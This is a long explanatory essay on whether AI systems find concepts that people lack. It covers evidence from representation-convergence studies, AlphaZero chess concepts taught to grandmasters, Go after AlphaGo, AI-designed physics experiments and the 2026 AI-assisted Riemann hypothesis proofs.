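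The network's design matters too. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, an essay by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, describes networks trained on a curve like the motion of a weight on a spring. They reproduced the part they had seen but failed to continue it correctly. When Wolfram changed the simple function applied inside each layer, the continuation changed to resemble the shape of the new function. He concludes that every model rests on assumptions. It follows from Fodor's argument that a machine's assumptions need not be the same as ours.

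The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI systems that far exceed people in a few applications and fall far below them elsewhere. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop her idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. Even within one subject, such a system may combine a superhuman insight with a mistake few people would make. They add that human abilities are also an odd mix, since people pick up language easily but struggle with abstract logic and cannot sense electric fields in water.

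Current AI has an unusual pattern of abilities, but this is only indirect evidence that it has unusual concepts. A calculator, for example, is better than any person at arithmetic without using a new concept of number.

Some processes may also contain no hidden concept for a machine to find, because there is no shortcut to predicting their outcome. Wolfram argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict the outcome with much less work than running the process itself. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule. It predicted the simple regions well but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

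### Reasons to expect familiar ones

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that most physical systems have short summaries. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, describe almost everything about them that matters to someone across the room. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that everyday human concepts correspond to such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

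*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, list each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. If a photograph of a beagle lies close to one of a terrier, their captions should lie close together too. Huh and colleagues found that the lists overlap more when the vision and language models are larger.

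*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues (2026), challenged this evidence. Unrelated representations can look similar by chance, so the study corrected the similarity scores for this. The growth in shared neighbours remained, but most of the growth in similarity across all items disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models' representations converge on which things are close together but not on the overall arrangement.

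Later work has reopened the question. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues show that the correction itself can make the broader agreement disappear, depending on how researchers handle the best score among many pairs of layers. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claim a strict form of agreement but rely on evidence for a loose one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement about relations extends beyond close neighbours to the wider structure linking all the items, but weakens substantially when the distances must match as well.

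*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using a similarity score on which 1 means complete agreement. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models processed their input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

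*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for converging representations, including evidence from human brains, as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what they are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic problem that measures based on correlation cannot settle whether a representation stands for dogs or for something that usually appears alongside dogs.

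Most of these models also learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so agreement between them might reflect human habits as much as the structure of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large, separate groups of people invented categories from scratch and also ended up with surprisingly similar systems, even though the individuals in them varied a good deal. This is limited evidence for natural categories, since all the participants had human brains.

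Even if every good learner eventually finds the same natural summaries of the world, a machine with better data might find one first. People should then be able to learn it, though perhaps only with help, because the hypothesis covers human minds too. Concepts that people cannot grasp are more likely if learners do not converge in this way.

### Combining ideas and changing the rules

Language models face an additional obstacle because they learn mainly from what people have written. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden helps describe this obstacle in *The Creative Mind* (1990), which distinguishes three kinds of creative work. The first combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, the second explores what a field's existing rules allow, and the third, the most radical, changes the rules so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before. For example, geometers worked within Euclid's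 axioms for about two thousand years, until mathematicians dropped the one about parallel lines, which led to the curved geometries that Einstein later needed.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) applies a similar contrast to AI. It describes language models as extraordinarily good at recombining existing knowledge but expresses doubt that they can reframe a whole field, as Darwin or Maxwell did. It notes that in many such cases, the data were available before anyone had the theory.

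Boden's distinction does not settle whether a concept is new, though. The concept of a pathogen combined older ideas about living things and causes of disease, and it still changed medicine. Computers can also change rules easily. In 2000 Wolfram had a computer work through possible axiom systems for logic and found a single axiom with six operations, where the simplest system known before had nine. He writes that he could never have constructed it himself. He could tell it was a success because he knew what he wanted and a program could prove it correct. A new scientific concept may have no such check until long after someone proposes it.

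*LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the strongest claim against language models, that they are structurally incapable of abduction, which means proposing a new explanation. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes abduction from deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many examples. He argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction and could not deduce its axioms, since deduction starts from axioms. But the scarcity of data shows only that induction was not enough for Einstein. Language models propose explanations all the time, so the question is whether they can propose good ones that nobody has thought of. Zahavy thinks models that simulate the physical world could provide the missing ability.

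The worry also has a mathematical version. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a true statement missing from the training data. Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why language models make things up, a model has almost no chance of producing one. The paper then adds a small "frontier" of conjectures that the data make plausible but do not settle. A model can make discoveries there, but it also produces false statements, and the paper sets an upper limit on the ratio of discoveries to false statements. This theory of new facts assumes a fixed set of possible statements, so it does not cover a concept that would make new statements possible.

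### Models that know nothing after 1900

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Such tests are attractive because the model cannot simply repeat an answer from its training data.

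Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running this test. According to Zhang, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop the idea. It failed on most attempts, usually by imitating the language of old physics books.

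Hla's result would be more discouraging if the model had been capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several historical models, including GPT-1900, the base model from Hla's project. The test was ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
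|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are unfair to a model trained on text up to 1900, but a system that does no better than guessing on the harder ones was unlikely to discover relativity. Even Qwen3-4B is tiny by 2026 standards. Historical models are weak partly because much less old text exists, and partly because scanning software garbles it.

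Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records can let such facts in. Luo and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps and web addresses, and during later training they limited answers almost entirely to words from the old source passages.

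Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. So far they have reported a smaller test, in which they asked a model to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after showing it a few examples. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Its training text predates digital computers, so this is a real but very small step beyond what it had read.

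### Making a modern model forget

Researchers can avoid the weakness of historical models by removing an idea from a modern one. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a result along with everything that leads directly to it, then asking the model to derive it again from more basic tools. A proof assistant or hidden tests would check the answer.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted knowledge of well-known computer science algorithms from language models and tested whether the models could reinvent them. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms, and those they did recover tended to be simple. Even without deletion, preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name lowered the recovery rate by 19–39%, which suggests that the models relied heavily on memory. Zhao and colleagues treat the results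 as roughly the most the models could do, since deletion can leave traces behind. However, deletion can also damage related knowledge, so a model might fail for reasons unrelated to its inventiveness.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise a conceptual change. A 20-billion-weight model read descriptions of two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of mass and motion and the older one based on the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when arbitrary labels replaced them. It still got the Einstein case right every time, perhaps because it recognised the episode without the names. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model,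 but it shows why success on a famous example is weak evidence of this ability.

The models in all these tests learned mostly by predicting human text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns a reward even if its reasoning resembles nothing in the training data. A model trained this way could move beyond the concepts it started with. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan told reporters that this was genuine conceptual progress, because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. But he added that it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and had made no leap like Einstein's.

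## Have machines found ideas that experts lacked, and could the experts learn them?

Machines have found strong ideas that experts lacked, and experts have learned some of them. Most of the evidence comes from chess and Go, where players have kept records for centuries and anyone can check whether a new idea helps players win.

The best-known example dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo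 had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

A concept would let players recognise when else to make a surprising move, so one such move is not enough to show that AlphaGo had found one. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by self-play, came closer. Silver describes how, over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard sequences people play in the corners of the board, then replaced some with its own, which top players now study and use. That it found the human sequences first fits the idea that good learners converge on the same concepts, at least until one overtakes the other.

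### Locating a chess concept in a network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though the program had taught itself to play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched AlphaZero systematically for concepts that people did not have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

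The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero was likely to have ideas that grandmasters lacked. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through its network and recorded the activity. In one late layer, the activity varied in 7,857 independent directions for the grandmasters' positions and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. No combination of the patterns from the grandmasters' games could therefore reproduce all the activity from AlphaZero's. The difference could still have come from unusual positions rather than new ideas, so the researchers needed a way to isolate one idea at a time.

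They used the way AlphaZero plans. Before each move it explores many possible continuations and estimates how good each one is. From a single position, the team took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity after every move of both. They then looked for a direction v in the activity along which the preferred line scored higher at every step t:

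v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activity numbers after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the matching list for the rejected line, and the product of v with each list measures how far that list lies along v. If a plan worked by avoiding something, the team reversed the inequality. Many directions pass this test, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, a choice that sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant detail.

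They applied this to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero had probably learned the ideas behind these differences late in training.

The team then discarded directions that were useless or familiar. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as a pupil an early training version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same move as the finished program. They trained it on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. Pupils taught this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

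To test for novelty, the team tried to rebuild each remaining direction from components of the activity produced by human games, and then from components produced by AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's components always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the directions tested. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games that grandmasters played. It could count an idea as new if grandmasters know it but seldom get to use it, so asking some grandmasters was the better test.

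### Four grandmasters take the test

Schut and colleagues recruited four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's choices and the lines it had calculated, but with no verbal explanation or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

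| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The article reports a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, but its own counts give a gain of 9 percentage points. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

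In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time matters because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the queen, the most powerful piece, for a bishop and a knight, then continues developing its other pieces, and White stands better. If the pawn had stayed at home, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

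Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues say the discovered concepts often combine known ones in ways that break the usual human principles. Such combinations fit Boden's first kind of creativity, unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. The team also says it is not clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody involved could put into words.

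The study had only four participants and no control group, so it shows little more than that this kind of teaching might work. The grandmasters could have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious moves and so are harder to influence in this way. A second group who studied the same number of AlphaZero puzzles on unrelated themes would have settled the point. The team ran that comparison on the pupil networks but not on people.

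The improvement is also much less certain than the article suggests, though it may well be real. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a margin of uncertainty) of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, this implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The team calls the result a proof of concept.

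### What happened to Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo would have played instead. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

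To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves started to come earlier and became much better. Before AlphaGo, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse, so for a professional, trying a new move had become nearly as good as playing a known one.

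Professionals had apparently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than simply memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's move, the rest still showed the improvement. Play also improved in moves 21 to 50, where memorised answers are little use because, by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line improved too.

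It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement, since professionals might have got better after 2016 for other reasons. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the free program their civilian peers were using, did not improve significantly, while those peers did.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how people open the game. He concludes that the change was incremental and that humans and machines are converging. But his measures concentrate on the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues looked at the first 60. Players could open as they always had and still play the next 50 moves differently.

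The evidence is mixed on whether professionals would have found these ideas without help. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that compared three centuries of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had been growing long before such programs existed, which suggests people were slowly moving toward the same ideas, and it grew much faster from 2017. But Shin's flat line from 1950 to 2016 suggests people might have taken a very long time to find them on their own.

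One reason for the delay is that experts who learn from each other can stop exploring an idea because someone they admire dislikes it. A program that learns by self-play is not subject to this influence. Beheim gives the example of an eighth move that Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised in 1996. The move was popular and had a respectable record of wins, but it soon vanished from professional play.

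### Passing an idea on after the machine has gone

People can also forget a good idea. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested when a machine's strategy survives among people who had no contact with the machine. In their experiment, 1,155 volunteers played a game of ten moves along the links of a network, gaining or losing points on each link. Players who always took the largest immediate gain could collect up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in all. Players who first accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

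The team arranged the volunteers in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations contained only people. In the other half, programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves and copied them. Players knew that some of the others might be machines but not which ones.

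The first human players tried six networks in five minutes of practice, while the programs trained on 1,000 and found the better strategy. One person out of 600 discovered it in the populations without machines, and 14 of those 15 populations never had it. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and nine of those populations kept it until the last generation, four generations after the machines had left. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the populations that began with machines described the strategy in writing, so many of them understood it.

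Unlike the chess study, this experiment has a proper control group, but its result depends a lot on the design of the game. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy themselves or could not learn it because it required a long and exact series of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted the game until the strategy was hard to find but easy to learn. The idea behind the strategy was also not new, since anyone who has saved money knows about accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. The experiment shows that people can learn a useful idea they would have struggled to find themselves, and that the idea can still be lost afterwards. It does not measure how many real scientific ideas are hard to find but easy to learn.

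### Strong play from unsound concepts

It is risky to infer from a win that the machine has a good idea, as this section has done so far. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used probes to test whether its layers registered six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the probes could tell whether a position showed a concept with up to 85% accuracy. In the deep layers, which lead directly to the choice of move, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question.

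Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes "alien" as it gets closer to choosing a move. That may be true, but the probes show only that human concepts become harder to read. For example, a deep layer might have dropped information about the centre because an earlier layer had already used it.

But they also found that the same network plays at close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, and that the probes are less accurate there. Control of the centre matters in both games, so a player who had mastered the concept in general should have coped better. The network seems to rely partly on patterns that hold only when the pieces start in their usual places.

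Superhuman Go programs also have serious blind spots. Researchers have found unusual arrangements of stones that lead these programs into blunders a competent amateur would see. A person who knows these arrangements can beat a program that would easily defeat a world champion in normal play. KataGo, which Shin's study used to judge play, has this weakness, but such arrangements are rare in professional games.

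A program can evidently win almost all the time by using a substitute for a concept, even if the substitute fails outside the situations the program trained on. People who learn from such a program may learn the substitute. Go players can discover the flaw by losing a game, which does little harm.

### What physicists got from a computer's design

The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that search through possible arrangements of laboratory equipment and calculate what each would do. Dharna and colleagues report that some of the resulting proposals looked impossible to physicists at first but later proved correct. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion describe how his team learned from one design a new way to entangle particles. Entangled particles give linked results when measured, and separate descriptions of each particle cannot explain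 the link.

A small example shows the principle. Certain crystals, when a laser shines into them, occasionally emit a pair of photons, the particles of light. Suppose four such crystals share four paths, a, b, c and d:

- crystal 1 sends its pair along a and b
- crystal 2 sends its pair along c and d
- crystal 3 sends its pair along a and c
- crystal 4 sends its pair along b and d

Crystals 1 and 2 emit horizontally polarised photons, meaning the light vibrates from side to side, while crystals 3 and 4 emit vertically polarised ones. The physicists keep only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives on every path. If two pairs caused such a run, they came from crystals 1 and 2 or from crystals 3 and 4, because any other two crystals would leave a path empty. Crystals 1 and 3, for instance, would put two photons on path a and none on path d.

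Now suppose the paths overlap so exactly that no measurement could reveal which crystals fired. Quantum mechanics then combines the two possibilities into one state, where H stands for horizontal and V for vertical:

(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩) / √2

All four photons are entangled because their paths overlap, although no crystal emitted an entangled pair. Krenn and three colleagues published this principle in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". Physicists had been overlapping photon paths from two crystals since the early 1990s, but the team learned a general method for entangling many photons from the computer's design.

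Working out such a principle usually took the team weeks. To make it easier, Krenn borrowed a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can see the characteristic consequences of a theory of it without calculating them exactly. Krenn and his colleagues then built Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. In the example, the four paths would be points and the crystals lines joining them. A physicist could find the useful runs just by looking for sets of lines that touch every point exactly once.

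One of Theseus's solutions produced entangled photons with two possible values each, along with a signal that the entangled state was ready. The physicists immediately understood why it worked and extended it to photons with many possible values. This is better evidence of learning than the grandmasters matching the chess machine's answers more often, because the physicists could state the idea and use it to solve problems the program had not been given.

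Krenn also worked with the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, using AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. These detectors split a laser beam and send the halves down long arms to measure tiny changes in the arms' length as a ripple in space passes through. Hundreds of researchers have spent twenty to thirty years improving them. The AI found more than a dozen designs that would, in theory, be more sensitive. Anyone with the right software can check the calculations, but after studying the designs for half a year, the team still could not see the overall idea that made them work.

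### Would anyone recognise a concept beyond human grasp?

The grandmasters, Go professionals and physicists all learned with a machine's help, so what they learned was within human grasp. The evidence shows that machines found some ideas before experts did, and that the experts could then learn at least part of them. It doesn't show whether people would have found those ideas without help, even given another fifty years, because nobody can rerun the history of Go without AlphaGo. Brinkmann and colleagues ran the one study that randomly assigned people to groups with or without machines, but their volunteers had only minutes to work.

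The gravitational-wave detectors are the best candidate for something beyond human grasp, but a weak one. Half a year is a short time in physics, and the team may yet find the idea, or someone else may with a program like Theseus. There may also be no idea to find. If a design works because a hundred small adjustments happen to fit together, it contains no hidden concept and, like the five-factor rules, has no short summary.

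Krenn and Champion think something like this could become common. People look for simple models because their memory and speed are limited, and a machine with greater resources could use models that nobody can simplify. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a current example. Biologists use its predictions but so far have not gained a new intuition about how proteins fold, unlike Go players, who gained one about Go.

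The teachability filter from the chess study suggests a way to tell these cases apart. If one program could teach an idea to a second program with a few dozen examples, and the second could then use it to solve new problems, that would be good evidence of a compact, reusable concept. If able people still could not use the concept after years of practice with the same examples and good tools, it would be a serious candidate for a concept beyond human grasp. Nobody has reported such a case. Schut and colleagues were unlikely to find one because they looked for ideas that people could learn. Scores failed to rise on five of the chess concepts, but each was tested with only about four puzzles before teaching and four after, which is too few to show that people could not learn them.

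Even if experts clearly failed to learn a concept, the teaching might have been poor. Locke's mistake about the science of matter also shows that a failure need not be permanent. A long record of failed teaching could make it probable that a concept is beyond human grasp, but people could judge the concept only from outside, by what the machine could do with it.

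## Did the AI proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

As far as mathematicians can tell, the AI proofs of 2026 did not need new concepts. Mathematics is a good test of whether important advances need concepts that humans don't yet have, because many experts expected its most famous open problem, the Riemann hypothesis, to need them. In October 2026 an AI system proved a weak form of the hypothesis, and in November a mathematician working with another AI proved the full hypothesis. Experts who studied the weaker result found only familiar concepts in it. They have not identified a new concept in the full proof either, but nobody has yet read all of it.

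Few people expected the Riemann proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on the problem in May 2026. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that he had no good idea how to start. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls two predictions by Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. In March, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, he said that it needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. Tao's date was far off, but the machines found roughly the kind of new connection between old areas that he had described in March.

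### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about a sixth of those up to 1,000. Nobody has a simple rule for where the next prime will fall, but a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula overshoots by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis is that this error grows, roughly, no faster than the square root of x, which for a trillion is a million.

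Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

This sum runs over all the whole numbers, but Leonhard Euler had found that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same value. Casey Dunn's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains that this is because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes.

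Riemann let s be a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the coordinates of a point on a plane. He looked for the points where the function equals zero. Each of the important zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes, and if the zero's real part is b, the wave's height grows roughly like x^b. All these zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2, so that no wave grows faster than the square root of x.

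### A weaker result from familiar parts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced 377 mathematical results by an AI model. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Until then, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who thinks the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from this weaker version.

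Quanta Magazine reports that the proof only revealed hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to introduce new ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of those ideas themselves as tools for a different problem, a pattern that Ernst Kummer noticed in the 1840s in cubic Gauss sums, which are totals that come from cubing whole numbers and taking remainders after division by a prime. According to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn did not expect to see the tools in OpenAI's proof. If the people who made the tools had not seen this use, others were even less likely to see it.

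In a related paper, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) used an AI prover to set a boundary of 1 − 1/6000 for a much larger family of functions that includes Riemann's. The strategy came from work on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which asks, among other things, how often the decimal for 1/p takes as long as possible to repeat. (The decimal for 1/7, 0.142857142857..., repeats every six digits, the longest possible for 7.) The hardest part was translating older work by David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson into a form a computer could check. That work concerns metaplectic forms, highly symmetric functions that have Gauss sums among their coefficients. Together these accounts suggest that mathematicians already knew how to get information about Gauss sums from metaplectic forms, and that the new step was using that information to rule out zeros.

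This proof is the best evidence that a very hard problem can be solved with existing concepts, because specialists have analysed it and recognised its components.

### What a proof assistant checks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes the generalized hypothesis as the next rung on a ladder of such conjectures. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant, without an accompanying paper.

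A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. For example, to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone defines "even" as "equal to 2 times a whole number", writes the two numbers as 2a and 2b, and shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A small core program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding what the proof is about, so the kernel can check a proof that no person has read.

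Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

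The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four satisfactorily within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is much less of a worry. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

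No program can settle the first question. Someone who defined the zeta function so that it never equals zero could "prove" the hypothesis in a line. Here the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already examined it. The statements about the related functions were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that two would be false if a "greater than" sign were "greater than or equal to". People can at least check the statements, because they take up about twenty lines rather than 17 million.

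### Was the proof unreadable because of its ideas?

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one has about 300,000. The compact edition also passed all the checks and is less than half a percent as long as the original.

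Most of the original's length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude produced it. A version in ordinary mathematical writing was more than 250,000 pages long, and its first theorem began with an explanation that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2, which any human author would have left out.

The compression is weaker evidence about what remains. At 40 lines to a page, even the compact edition would fill 1,900 pages. The readable edition is four times as long, so the shortest version is evidently not the clearest. Sernau's team may have shortened the proof by cutting repetition, or by finding better definitions that replaced long arguments with short ones. Better definitions might involve a new concept, but line counts can't show which method the team used.

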